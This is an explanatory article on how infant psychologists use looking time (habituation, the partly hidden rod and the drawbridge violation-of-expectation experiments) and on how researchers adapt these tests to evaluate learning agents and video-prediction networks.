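# Testing learning agents with experiments from infant psychology

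## How infants are tested without words, and why machines are given the same tests

Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists infer what they perceive, remember or expect from their behaviour, especially what they look at and for how long. Since the early 2000s, researchers have run adapted versions of the same experiments on artificial neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers), including simulated infants with movable eyes and networks that only receive video. Instead of a real infant's looking time, researchers measure how long the simulated gaze rests on a display, or how large the network's error is when it predicts what will come next.

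### Looking as a measurement

For much of the twentieth century, research on infant vision looked unpromising. Kellman and Arterberry (2006) quote Riesen, who wrote in 1947 that "a young baby is too helpless to respond differentially to visual excitation". Hamer (2016) recounts that as late as the mid-1950s, researchers believed newborns could not see patterns at all because the eye and visual cortex were too immature. The American psychologist Robert Fantz did much to change this, starting in the late 1950s, by measuring looking, which even very young babies do well. He found that infants look longer at a patterned picture, such as a checkerboard, than at a plain one. A baby who does that reliably must see some difference between the two.

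Fantz's method, preferential looking, shows an infant two displays at once and compares how long the infant looks at each. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues against a later looking-time method but accepts this one as the least controversial, because its conclusions go so little beyond what is measured. Paulus cites an experiment in which Bushnell showed babies a few hours old their mother's face and a stranger's. Babies who had spent very little time with their mother had no consistent preference; after a few hours of exposure, they preferred her face. Null results are hard to interpret, because infants who look equally at two pictures may see no difference, or may see it and have no preference.

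In most modern studies the infant controls the length of each trial. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 experiments on 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. In all of them a trial ended once the infant had looked away for a set time, typically two seconds, and most also had a maximum trial length of 30 to 120 seconds. Looking time is the number of seconds the infant spent looking at the display before the trial ended, usually timed by a person watching the baby. About three-quarters of the studies stated that this person did not know the order of the test displays. Someone who knows the hypothesis can easily record a look as longer than it was.

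Preferential looking is of little use when infants have no prior preference between two displays, so experimenters create one. Fantz reported in 1964 that infants look less and less at a repeated picture relative to a new one. This decline is called habituation, and the recovery of looking when a display seems new to them is called dishabituation. Neither requires much cognitive sophistication. Kunin and colleagues point out that biologists have found habituation in organisms from slime moulds to people.

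### A habituation experiment, step by step

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether six-month-olds can tell a ball from a cube of the same colour and size. A baby sits facing a screen. A flashing pattern draws its eyes to the centre, the ball appears, and a timer runs until the baby looks away for two seconds. Then the ball appears again. One baby's looking times might run as follows (the numbers are invented):

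| Trial with the ball | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of looking (invented) | 20 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

Psychologists commonly end this phase when a baby's average looking time on the last three trials falls below half the average on the first three. This baby averaged 17 seconds on trials 1 to 3, so the threshold is 8.5 seconds. Trials 5 to 7 average about 8.7 seconds, just above the threshold. Trials 6 to 8 average about 7.7 seconds, so the phase ends after trial 8.

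The psychologist then shows the baby two test displays, the ball again and then the cube. The baby might look at the ball for 7 seconds and at the cube for 13. Other babies see the cube first, so that the order cannot explain the result, and half of the group habituates to the cube instead, so that a general liking for cubes cannot explain it either. If the whole group looks longer at whichever shape is new, the psychologist concludes that infants of this age can distinguish the two displays and can remember the first one for at least a few seconds. The infants could have used the corners, the outline or the shading to tell them apart, and finding out which takes further experiments that change one feature at a time.

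*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that the stopping rule is meant to bring every infant to a similar state before the test, so that looking times during the test reflect the test display and not differences in where the infants started. Published experiments also set practical limits. *Visual habituation in deaf and hearing infants*, for instance, limited each trial to 20 seconds and ended the phase after 18 trials even if the infant had not met the criterion. Paulus notes that what to conclude about infants who never meet it is open to debate.

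Familiarisation is simpler, because every infant gets the same fixed number of trials. Kunin and colleagues pooled 38 experiments of each kind. Some infants are still interested in the first display when familiarisation ends, and accordingly the response to visual novelty was clearly larger in the habituation experiments. Infants sometimes look longer at the *familiar* display. The usual explanation is that they had not finished taking it in, but the evidence for this is patchy, and *ManyBabies 5*, a plan for a large study of the question, describes the causes of infants' visual preferences as poorly understood.

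### "This is new" and "this should not have happened"

In the ball-and-cube experiment, longer looking means "this is new compared with what I saw". Psychologists also use looking time to support a much stronger inference, in which longer looking means "this should not have happened". The method that relies on it, violation of expectation, compares looking at an event that breaks a rule with looking at a similar event that keeps it. It grew out of habituation research in the 1980s, with a 1985 experiment in which a rotating screen appeared to pass through a hidden box. For some years researchers treated it as an extension of the older method. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, separate the two as "familiar-novel" and "possible-impossible" tasks. (Baillargeon helped to devise the method, and the three write as its defenders.)

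A familiar-novel task needs habituation trials, because without them neither display is more familiar than the other. A possible-impossible task can sometimes do without them, because infants bring the relevant experience from outside the laboratory. Margoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Needham and Baillargeon in which 4.5-month-olds, with no earlier trials, watched a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it. In both cases the box stayed where it was released. The infants looked longer at the box in mid-air, but this difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

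In some experiments the two inferences lead to opposite predictions. Gergely and colleagues habituated 12-month-olds to an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. They then removed the barrier. In one test the small circle went straight across, which the infants had not seen before. In the other it jumped as before, although nothing was in its way. Infants responding only to novelty would have looked longer at the straight path, but these infants looked longer at the jump. The effect disappeared for infants who had seen the barrier standing out of the circle's way from the start, so the jump was not simply more eye-catching. Margoni and colleagues say that the infants were "surprised", which in this literature means only that they detected a violation, since babies seldom look astonished and more often go still and sober.

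Kunin and colleagues measured responses to novelty and to violations of expectation in the same infants. In the experiments they pooled, even the expected test event contained something visually new, such as a different path of motion. The increase in looking from the last habituation or familiarisation trial to the expected event therefore measures the response to novelty, and it averaged 1.7 seconds. The further increase from the expected to the unexpected event measures the response to a violation, and it averaged 2.1 seconds. Different factors predicted the size of the two responses, which suggests that the second is not just more of the first. Infants who habituated faster responded more strongly to novelty, but their speed did not predict their response to violations. Studies of older infants found smaller violation effects but no such difference for novelty. This age trend is hard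 to interpret because researchers may well design subtler tests for older babies.

This seems to be good evidence that two processes are at work, with some qualifications. One of two tests for publication bias suggested that weak violation results were missing from the record, and correcting for this shrank the effect without removing it. The separation is also statistical, so it does not show whether an infant who looks longer at a floating box holds a general rule about support or something much narrower. Paulus similarly argues that the displays contain so many features that a researcher cannot be sure which event is more familiar to the baby.

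### Learning agents and prediction error

A learning agent is a program that changes with experience. The fullest examples have a simulated body. *SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020) describes a virtual infant in a virtual home, and compares the agent's task to facing a panel of a million unlabelled lamps, which stand for its senses, and a million unlabelled buttons, which stand for its muscles. A hundred times a second the agent reads the lamps and presses some buttons, and it has to discover how the two are connected. Its eyes combine a sharp central view 8 degrees wide with a blurred view of 100 degrees, so it must turn them to inspect anything closely, and a researcher can record where they point and for how long. A network that only watches video is a learning agent in a more limited sense. It has no eyes to turn away, so a researcher who wants an equivalent of looking time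 has to use a different measure.

Many of the networks given these tests are trained only to predict the next frame of a video from the frames before it. For a clip of a ball rolling to the right, the network receives the first few frames and outputs a picture of the next one. At the start of training, this picture is close to noise. The training program measures the difference between the picture and the real next frame, then adjusts each of the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced that difference. It repeats this, often millions of times, on many clips. Nobody labels the ball or explains rolling, but the network comes to place the ball a little further to the right in its output because doing so reduces the difference.

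A network's prediction error is the difference between what it predicted and what then appeared. *Great expectations* (Stahl and Kibbe, 2022) uses the same term for a mismatch between what infants expected and what they observed, and points out that several otherwise different theories of learning hold that such errors drive learning. This makes prediction error a natural stand-in for looking time. However, psychologists measure how long an infant looks and infer an error from it, while researchers measure a network's error directly and decide to treat it as looking.

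To run a violation-of-expectation test, the researcher stops adjusting the trained network and shows it two videos. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side. In the other, it never comes out, and the screen drops to show an empty floor. A larger error on the second video counts as a correct response. But the error is ambiguous in the same way as infant looking, because it also rises when a scene merely looks unlike the training videos, as it could with odd wallpaper. Kunin and colleagues conclude that computational models of infants should represent visual novelty and violated expectation as separate signals. Researchers who have only a single error score instead rely on matched pairs of videos, which differ only in the violation.

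Habituation tests are harder to adapt for machines. Once training stops, a network that keeps no memory between showings produces the same error on the eighth showing as on the first, so there is no decline to measure. A habituation test therefore needs an agent that keeps learning during the experiment or has some other internal state that changes with repetition.

### The case for giving machines infant tests

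In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested building an intelligent machine by writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to simulate an adult's. Testing machines as psychologists test children is a further step, and Moore, Oakes and colleagues set out the argument for it in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They belonged to an evaluation team in Machine Common Sense, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2018. One branch of the programme used the abilities of infants and toddlers as its benchmarks.

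Researchers give machines infant tests partly because the tests need no language. Pothula and colleagues observe that most proposed tests of human-level intelligence, including the Turing test, require language, which rules them out for an agent whose simulated life stops at twelve months. This reason is weaker for current systems that can answer questions about a video in words. Even for these systems, a test without words has some use, because a fluent answer about falling objects may be based more on the system's training text than on the video.

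Moore and colleagues put more weight on experimental design. An ordinary benchmark gives one overall score, from which a developer can learn little about why a system failed. The team instead built its tests as developmental psychologists do, varying one feature of a scene at a time. In one test, an object crosses a room and the system must signal whether the scene is plausible. The object moves straight across, moves across and in depth, or is tossed in an arc. The scenes also vary in whether the object moves continuously or vanishes briefly on the way, whether the room contains screens that hide it, and whether the object appeared in training. This gives 24 kinds of scene, and comparing two that differ in only one feature isolates the effect of that feature.

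On average, the systems did better on plausible scenes when nothing hid the object, and better with straight movement than with a toss. Every system was also more likely to label a plausible scene implausible than the reverse. That bias would be easy to miss in a test made up only of impossible events, because a program that labeled every scene implausible would get a perfect score. The same program would score 50%, the chance level, on an even mix of plausible and implausible scenes. The team therefore included scenes in which very little happens, to measure how often a system labels them plausible.

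Infant research also provides the ages at which abilities appear. Infants come to see a partly hidden rod as a single object at around four months, for example, and Pothula and colleagues propose using such milestones to track an agent's development. The order in which abilities appear may be more informative than any one age. According to Margoni and colleagues, infants notice at about 3.5 months that something is wrong when a tall object disappears completely behind a short screen. They miss the same violation with a short container until about 7.5 months, with a short cover until 12, and with a short tube until 14. A machine that began passing all four versions at once would have learned in a different way from infants. The ages need careful handling because each is an average for a group of babies responding to a particular display, and because months of life have no obvious equivalent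 in hours of training video.

Moore and colleagues regard the ability to apply existing skills to new situations, with little or no retraining, as one of the few agreed marks of common sense. Infant experiments test this almost automatically, because babies learn about objects at home and then face a puppet stage or a screen they have never seen. The team could not reproduce that for machines. They gave developers a program that generated practice scenes in the same simulated environment as the test. The program produced only plausible scenes and left out some of the shapes, sizes and movements used in the test. Developers could also add any other training data. A system that passed had therefore generalised to objects and events missing from the practice scenes, but it could have trained in rooms much like those in the test.

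## The partly hidden rod: what infants see at different ages

An adult who sees the two ends of a broomstick sticking out from behind a box sees one broomstick rather than two separate pieces. Psychologists call this perceptual completion, or perception of object unity, and call the box an occluder because it hides part of the stick. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used habituation to find out whether four-month-olds do the same.

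They had three theories in mind. Gestalt psychologists held that people are born with a tendency to organise what they see into the simplest shapes, so infants should see two pieces that line up and match in colour as one object. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young infants see only a patchwork of visible surfaces, and learn to perceive objects over their first two years by acting on them. Spelke favoured a third view, that infants begin life with a conception of objects as connected things that move as units. If so, two surfaces that move together should look connected to an infant, whatever their shapes and colours.

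### One rod or two pieces

The first experiment had 32 infants, aged just under four months on average. Each sat about 95 cm from a curtained display. For 16 of them, the curtain opened on a thin black rod, 53 cm long and slightly tilted, that slid from side to side behind a wooden block (later papers call it a box). The box hid the middle of the rod throughout the movement. For half of the infants, the "rod" was really two aligned pieces with a gap behind the box, which looked identical from the front.

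The curtain closed each time the infant looked away, and opened again three seconds later, until the infant's looking time had fallen by half. This took between seven and eight trials on average. Kellman and Spelke then removed the box and showed two displays in alternation, three times each. One was the complete rod, and the other was a broken rod, two pieces with a 10 cm gap where the box had been. Both moved from side to side as before.

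The main measure was recovery, which is how much longer an infant looked at the first showing of a test display than at the last habituation trial. Recovery averaged 0.6 seconds for the complete rod and 32.2 seconds for the broken rod.

The other 16 infants provided a baseline. During habituation they saw the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still, which does not look like a single object to an adult. They then saw the same two test displays as the first group, and their looking recovered about equally to both (8.2 and 7.9 seconds), so infants have no general preference for broken rods. The baseline also controls for the fact that looking tends to rise a little after habituation whatever appears next, because habituation ends after a few short looks, some of them short by chance. The difference between the groups was large but came mainly from the first pair of test trials. On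 the second pair, the infants who had seen the whole rod move showed no reliable preference.

### Why longer looking at the broken rod implies one rod

As with the ball and the cube, the inference relies on infants looking longer at what is new to them. The broken rod is new to an infant who saw one long rod passing behind the box, while the complete rod is new to an infant who saw two short pieces that each stopped at the edge of the box. Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1994), in *The Role of Three-dimensional Depth Cues in Infants' Perception*, point out that the broken rod is the closer match to the habituation display, since the middle of the rod was never visible. An infant who compared only visible surfaces should therefore have looked longer at the complete rod.

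Whole rods and pairs of short rods both exist, so neither test display is impossible, and this is what Margoni and colleagues call a familiar-novel task. The baseline infants looked no longer at the same two pieces moving in step than at the complete rod. This suggests that infants don't find two pieces moving together with nothing between them strange in themselves, even if they expect things that move together to be connected.

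### What the infants needed to see

Kellman and Spelke varied the habituation display in further experiments to find out which features of the moving rod had mattered. Each row of the table gives the average recovery of 16 infants.

| Display during habituation | Recovery to complete rod (seconds) | Recovery to broken rod (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moves behind a still box | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top of the rod moves | 8.2 | 7.9 |
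| Rod and box both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Rod and box move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Box moves in front of a still rod | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Complete rod, still, in front of the box | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Broken rod, still, in front of the box | 2.1 | −2.0 |

When nothing moved, the infants looked about equally at the two rods. Other infants, who had habituated to a still rod in full view, looked longer at whichever rod they had not seen, so infants could tell the two apart. Kellman and Spelke also checked whether infants faced with a still scene attend only to the nearest object, the box. They tested a new group with rod pieces so short that the gap between them was larger than the box. Infants who had habituated to the still, partly hidden rod recovered to the pieces (6.7 seconds) but not to the complete rod (−0.5 seconds). They had evidently noticed the visible ends, but they seem to have had no definite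 impression of what lay between them.

A still triangle with its middle hidden gave the same result as the still rod, with recovery of 3.7 seconds to the complete triangle and 3.3 to the broken one. Its simple, symmetrical shape did not help infants see it as whole, which is evidence against the gestalt theory. In another experiment, a black rod above the box moved together with an irregular red polygon with black speckles below it. Infants recovered more when the two parts were then shown separate (19.6 seconds) than when they were shown joined (5.4). Ten university students rated the displays differently. They judged the still rod and the still triangle to be connected, and among the displays they saw as one object, their impression of unity was weakest for the rod and polygon.

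Kellman and Spelke concluded that four-month-olds perceive a partly hidden object as whole when its visible parts move together behind a still occluder, and that shape and colour have no evident effect. In *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth*, Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986) concluded that infants also do this when the whole object moves in a straight line in any direction, including towards or away from them. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that the object itself must move, and that a shift of its image at the infant's eye is not enough.

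The claim that only motion matters has held up less well. Bulf's doctoral thesis, *Object Perception in Early Infancy*, describes a 1996 experiment in which Johnson and Aslin showed four-month-olds four displays, all with rod parts that moved together. Infants looked longer at the broken rod when the parts lined up in front of a background of dots. They had no preference when there were no dots, or when the parts were out of line but a smooth curve could still have joined them. When no smooth curve could have joined the parts, infants looked longer at the complete rod. Johnson proposed that infants combine several kinds of information and see a partly hidden object as whole once the total passes a threshold that falls with age. This fits the later results better than a rule about motion alone, but it does not easily explain why infants in 1983 saw the rod and polygon as connected.

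### From birth to four months

If infants are born with a conception of objects as connected units, newborns should respond as four-month-olds do. Slater's team in Exeter ran the experiment on newborns in 1990 and found the opposite preference. The newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces.

The newborns may have responded this way because they saw the rod and the box in one plane, since the rod was only about 4 mm behind the box and newborns see poorly. In that case there was no hidden part to fill in. Slater and colleagues tested this explanation in 1994 by placing the box 15 cm in front of the rod, a distance that newborns can very probably detect. The 16 babies, about three days old on average, still looked longer at the complete rod.

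In *Newborn Infant's Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996) then made the task as easy for newborns as they could. They cut the height of the box from 4.4 to 2.4 cm, kept a large gap in depth, and added a dotted background that the rod covered and uncovered as it moved. The 16 babies who finished were 42 hours old on average. Thirteen looked longer at the complete rod, which took up 66% of their looking time. Another 22 babies fell asleep, cried or fussed before the end, so the results describe fewer than half of those who started, though they matched those of two earlier experiments.

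Two-month-olds fall in between. In experiments reviewed in *How Infants Learn About the Visual World* (Johnson, 2010), they looked equally at the two rods after seeing the standard display. When Johnson and Aslin made more of the rod visible, by using a lower box or one with gaps in it, they looked longer at the broken rod. Bulf also describes a 1999 study in which one-month-olds saw a pattern of wide stripes as continuing behind a narrow occluder, but not behind a broad one. By four months, infants see the moving rod as whole without such help. They do not seem to see a partly hidden still object as whole until six to eight months.

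The age at which infants pass therefore depends heavily on the display. Two-month-olds pass or fail according to the height of the box, and four-month-olds according to whether the background has dots.

Two later studies challenged the newborn results. Valenza, Leo and colleagues (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, suspected that newborns could not detect the rod's smooth movement. They used stroboscopic motion, in which the rod parts switched between two positions every half second without passing through the space between. Babies with an average age of 72 hours then looked longer at the broken rod, though newborns shown continuous motion in the same study did not. Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, reported that newborns preferred the broken rod after habituating to a rod behind an illusory box, suggested by four separate fragments,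 and also after habituating to a standard rod and box. They found no such preference when they rotated the fragments so that no box appeared.

Johnson, Davidow and colleagues (2008), in *Development of Perceptual Completion Originates in Information Acquisition*, gave three reasons to doubt the 2006 result. Newborns can detect smooth motion, so it is unclear why only jumps should help them. No evidence shows that infants see a jumping image as one object travelling through space, as adults do. And the display had a plain black background, although older infants fail with flat computer displays that lack background texture. These are reasons for caution, not a failed replication. The 2011 result with a standard rod and box, however, directly conflicts with the Exeter experiments, and the two remain hard to reconcile.

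### Where infants look

Two- and three-month-olds are useful for studying how completion develops, because some of them show it and others do not. Johnson, Slemmer and Amso (2004), in *Where Infants Look Determines How They See*, recorded the eye movements of three-month-olds during habituation. Infants who then preferred the broken rod at test had looked more at the two visible parts of the rod, and had looked back and forth between them more often, than the other infants did.

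Johnson, Davidow and colleagues repeated this with younger infants and also tested a rival explanation, that infants may start to complete the rod when they become able to see that its two parts move in the same direction. They gave 20 infants, aged 58 to 97 days, four tasks on one day. The infants looked at the rod and box while the device recorded their gaze, followed a moving toy with their eyes, did the standard habituation test, and saw pairs of moving dot patterns. In one pattern of each pair, all the dots moved the same way, and in the other, a middle band moved against the rest. An infant who reliably looks more at the second pattern must be able to tell directions of motion apart.

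As a group, the infants showed no sign of completion: they spent 48% of their looking time in the test on the broken rod. Individual infants differed widely. For every ten percentage points more of an infant's eye movements that were aimed at the moving rod parts, the infant's preference for the broken rod was about 5.5 points higher. Sensitivity to the direction of motion did not predict this preference, and neither did age within this narrow range, how often the infants moved their eyes, or how widely. The two predictors together accounted for about 30% of the variation, and with only 20 infants the size of the effect is uncertain.

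This could mean that infants learn to complete objects by looking at the right parts of them, or that infants who already see one rod look at it differently, perhaps to confirm what they see. Amso and Johnson (2006), in *Learning by Selection*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave 22 three-month-olds the rod test and, on the same day, a search task in which one target differed from many identical upright bars. Infants who were better at finding the target were also more likely to show completion. Seeing a rod as whole could hardly help an infant find an odd bar, so Johnson argues that a general skill in directing the eyes comes first and completion follows from it.

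The argument weakens the reverse explanation but leaves another open. Some infants' brains may be more mature than others', which would improve their eye control and object perception separately. All three studies measured where infants chose to look without changing it.

### Innate or learned

Nativists hold that infants do not learn the basic conception of an object. *Perception of Object Persistence* (Bremner, Slater and Johnson) describes a dominant nativist account, in which infants reason about events from innate core knowledge. Kellman and Spelke argued that four-month-olds complete the rod before they can reach for and grasp objects, so they cannot have learned to do so by handling things, which was Piaget's explanation. This is strong evidence against Piaget's explanation but weaker evidence against learning by looking, since Johnson estimates that infants have had several hundred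 hours of visual experience by two months.

The best evidence that an animal can complete objects without learning comes from chicks. Regolin and Vallortigara exposed newly hatched chicks to a partly covered cardboard triangle, so that the chicks became attached to it as they would to their mother. The chicks later chose to stay near a whole triangle rather than near the fragments they had seen. Johnson replies that this is the only such finding among animal studies, and that adult pigeons apparently see only the fragments. Slater and colleagues add that chicks are far more developed at hatching than human babies are at birth. A chick's brain may already be able to do something that a human brain can do only later, after growth or experience.

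For humans, the nativist case depends on explaining why newborns fail. The usual explanation is that newborns have a conception of an object, but their eyesight does not give them the information they need to use it. Slater and colleagues took this possibility seriously in 1994, citing evidence that the brain's detectors for direction of motion begin to work between one and two months of age. The experiments by Valenza's group provide the most direct support. However, their babies were about three days old and may already have learned from experience. In Bushnell's experiment, described earlier, a few hours of exposure were enough for newborns to prefer their mother's face.

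Weak motion detection also does not fully explain the newborns' behaviour. When four-month-olds see a still rod, there is no common motion to detect, and they look equally at the two test displays. If newborns merely missed the common motion, we might expect them to do the same. But in the Exeter studies they consistently looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces that ended at the box.

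*Development of Perceptual Completion in Infancy* (Johnson, 2004) reports another experiment on motion. Two-month-olds completed the rod when its parts lined up across a narrow box, but not when the box was wide or the parts were out of line. Other two-month-olds could distinguish parts moving together from parts moving in opposite directions in all three displays. The failures to complete the rod therefore do not seem to come from an inability to detect motion, though Johnson and his colleagues later conceded that infants could have made this distinction from the parts' positions alone.

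On the learning account, infants are born able to separate visible surfaces, and then learn to assemble them into objects as they gain control of their eyes. The gradual improvement from birth to four months fits this account and brain maturation equally well. Experiments that change what infants have seen are better evidence. Johnson describes one in which a ball passed completely behind a box. Four-month-olds who watched this display were no better at looking ahead to where the ball would come out than infants who saw it come out on a random side. Those who first watched the ball move for four trials with no box in the way looked ahead more often, even if the ball had moved vertically in training and horizontally in the test. In a later experiment, the benefit disappeared after a 30-minute wait, but one reminder trial brought it back.

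Here experience did cause the change, within minutes. But the training may only have reminded infants of an ability they already had, and following a ball out of sight is a different task from seeing the two ends of a rod as one object. A closer test of the learning account would be to direct infants' gaze to the moving ends of the rod and then measure whether more of them looked longer at the broken rod.

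## Impossible events, and the dispute over what longer looking means

Both rods in Kellman and Spelke's rod-and-box test were physically possible. Two years after that test was published, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed infants an impossible event in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985). The experiment tested object permanence, the understanding that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight.

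Piaget thought that infants under about nine months do not understand that hidden objects still exist, because they do not lift a cloth to get a toy that they have just watched someone cover. But lifting a cloth to grasp a toy takes two coordinated actions, and infants begin to combine actions this way at about the same age. A younger infant might know where the toy is but be unable to act on that knowledge, so a fairer test would require only looking.

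### The drawbridge experiment

The 21 infants, just under five and a half months old on average, sat facing a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a stage like a drawbridge. The screen started flat on the floor, pointing towards the infant. During habituation it repeatedly swung up through 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, then swung back. Infants took about seven trials to habituate.

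An experimenter then put a bright yellow box, 15 cm high, behind the screen. The infant could see the box until the rising screen hid it. Two test events followed in alternation, for up to three pairs of trials:

- In the possible event, the screen rose through 120 degrees, reached the hidden box, stopped and came back.
- In the impossible event, the screen carried on through the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box standing where it had been.

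The trick used a one-way mirror. The experimenters switched the lights to replace the infant's view of one stage with the reflection of an identical stage that had no box. They also switched the lights during habituation so that the slight flicker would not be new.

The impossible event repeated the movement the infants had habituated to, while the possible event had a new, shorter one. Infants who ignored the hidden box should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. The infants instead looked longer at the impossible event, on all three pairs of trials and whichever event came first. The paper gives the average looking times only in a graph. If infants had no preference, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in 10,000.

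Another 22 infants saw the same movements with the box beside the screen's path, so both rotations were possible. They showed no overall preference. Those who saw the full rotation first looked longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials.

### From looking longer to expecting

Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds understand that a hidden object continues to exist, and that one solid object cannot pass through another. Their argument can be set out in steps:

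1. Infants looked longer when the screen rotated fully with the box in its path than when it stopped at the box.
2. They did not do so because of how familiar, large or eye-catching the movement was.
3. So they were responding to the conflict between the movement and the hidden box.
4. They could detect that conflict only if they took the box to be still there, in the same place, and took it to be solid.
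5. So they expected the screen to stop.

Critics have disputed whether step 1 is reliable, whether the control group is enough to establish step 2, and whether step 4 credits infants with more than they need.

### Familiar movements and larger ones

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that infants in the drawbridge experiment could have looked longer at the impossible event because they preferred what was familiar. That event repeated a movement they had already seen and might not have finished taking in.

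They set out the problem as a sum. Let L be an infant's general level of looking. Add R if the test rotation differs from the habituation rotation, and subtract R if it is the same. Do likewise with B for a change in whether a box is present. Finally, add P if the event is impossible and subtract P if it is possible. After habituation to the full rotation without a box, the predicted looking times are:

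- impossible event: L − R + B + P
- possible event: L + R + B − P

The first exceeds the second by 2P − 2R. Infants will therefore look longer at the impossible event if impossibility attracts them (P is positive), but also if they merely prefer the familiar rotation (R is negative). An experiment with one habituation event and two test events cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Bogartz and colleagues habituated three groups of 12 infants to different events, then tested all the infants on four events. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

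| Seen during habituation | Full rotation, no box | Short rotation, no box | Short rotation, box (possible) | Full rotation, box (impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rotation, no box | 11.0 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Short rotation, box | 20.4 | 16.4 | 10.4 | 18.9 |
| Full rotation, box | 13.3 | 20.1 | 17.6 | 12.1 |

Infants looked longest when both the rotation and the presence of the box had changed. Adding P to a model that already included both changes did not improve its fit. Infants who habituated to the impossible event did so about as quickly as the others, which counts against the view that the event surprised them.

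The top row repeats the original experiment, and infants looked longer at the *possible* event, though not reliably. Bogartz and colleagues explained this by dividing the 12 infants into five who preferred the familiar rotation and seven who preferred the new one. The five looked longer at the impossible event. This explanation is nearly circular, because the looking times used to sort the infants included the ones to be explained. Another problem is that an event with a changed rotation always came first, when infants tend to look longest. The statistical analysis adjusts for this, but the averages in the table do not.

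Their second experiment is more convincing because it manipulated familiarity directly. They showed 52 infants either three or seven trials of one rotation without a box, then gave them test trials in random order. Infants who had seen three trials of the full rotation looked about seven seconds longer at full rotations than at short ones, while those who had seen seven looked about one second longer at short rotations. So familiarity can produce the drawbridge result, and enough further exposure can remove it. Bogartz and colleagues add that Schilling reproduced the 1985 result but found that infants who had first seen the short rotation looked longer at the possible event. Cohen and Cashon found that older, well-habituated infants preferred novelty, with no sign that impossibility mattered.

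It is less clear whether familiarity *did* produce the original result. The infants in the 1985 study saw about seven habituation trials, and all but one met the habituation criterion. In the second experiment by Bogartz and colleagues, infants showed no preference for the familiar rotation after that many trials, although the trials in the two studies were not identical. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the drawbridge test with younger infants. Margoni and colleagues point out that the 3.5-month-olds who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who failed to habituate looked equally at both. If infants preferred displays they had not finished processing, the pattern should have been the reverse.

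Rivera, Wakeley and Langer proposed that infants simply prefer to watch more motion. In their study, infants looked longer at the impossible event without any habituation, and looked longer at a 180-degree rotation than at a 112-degree one when there was no box. The 1985 control group is evidence against this explanation, and Bogartz and colleagues also found no preference for more motion during habituation.

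Much therefore depends on that control group. It had the same habituation and saw the same movements as the main group, so familiarity and a liking for motion should have affected both groups equally. But the groups differed in how long they could study the box before the test. The control infants could look for as long as they liked, about nine seconds at a time, while the main group had three seconds. Baillargeon and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and reported no direct test of the difference between them. Finding a reliable preference in only one group does not by itself show that the groups differ.

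### How much the infants need to know

If the infants did respond to the box, Meltzoff and Moore argued that they need only have remembered it. On this account, an infant stores a picture of the box in its place, later notices that the place looks empty, and looks longer because the scene does not match the picture. The infant need not believe anything about where the box is while it is hidden.

The American psychologist Marshall Haith objected more generally that researchers might rule out one or two simple explanations of a result, but dozens more would remain. He also suggested that infants who see a strange event may feel only a vague unease, without any idea of what is wrong.

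Margoni and colleagues reply with experiments in which the strange event stays the same but infants receive information that would explain it. In one, 5.5-month-olds watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. The rabbit never appeared in the window. Infants looked longer when the rabbit was tall enough to be seen there than when it was too short. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and looked equally long at both events. They seem to have worked out that one rabbit had gone behind the screen and a second had come out.

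Bogartz and colleagues explained the original rabbit result differently. They suggested that infants look only at the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, so they notice the new window when the rabbit is tall but not when it is short. Margoni and colleagues consider this far-fetched, because the window was about seven times the size of the face and infants saw the two events in alternation. The explanation also does not easily explain why a glimpse of a second rabbit should matter.

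A similar experiment used a box that disappeared from behind one of two adjacent screens. Six-month-olds looked longer if they had seen that the box was inert, but not if they had seen it move by itself, since it could then have slipped behind the other screen. Results like these are hard to explain as vague unease, and they are the best evidence for the method.

Margoni and colleagues agree that a difference in looking time is never enough without such controls. Results that contradict the prediction are harder to interpret. If infants fail to look longer at a violation, they may have had too few trials beforehand, or too many, or been tired. If they look longer at the expected event, they may have been avoiding a distressing one or keeping watch on a character that had behaved badly. Margoni and colleagues call their explanations of reversed results tentative, but further experiments support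 some of them. In one study, 12-month-olds looked longer when a faceless animated shape approached a character that had helped it up a hill than when it approached one that had pushed it down, even though approaching the helper was the expected choice. Margoni and colleagues suggest that the infants were also trying to work out which way the characters were facing. In later experiments the characters had eyes, which showed where they were facing, and infants looked longer at the unexpected choice. Explanations of this kind need such support, because an account that can explain longer looking at either event predicts little by itself.

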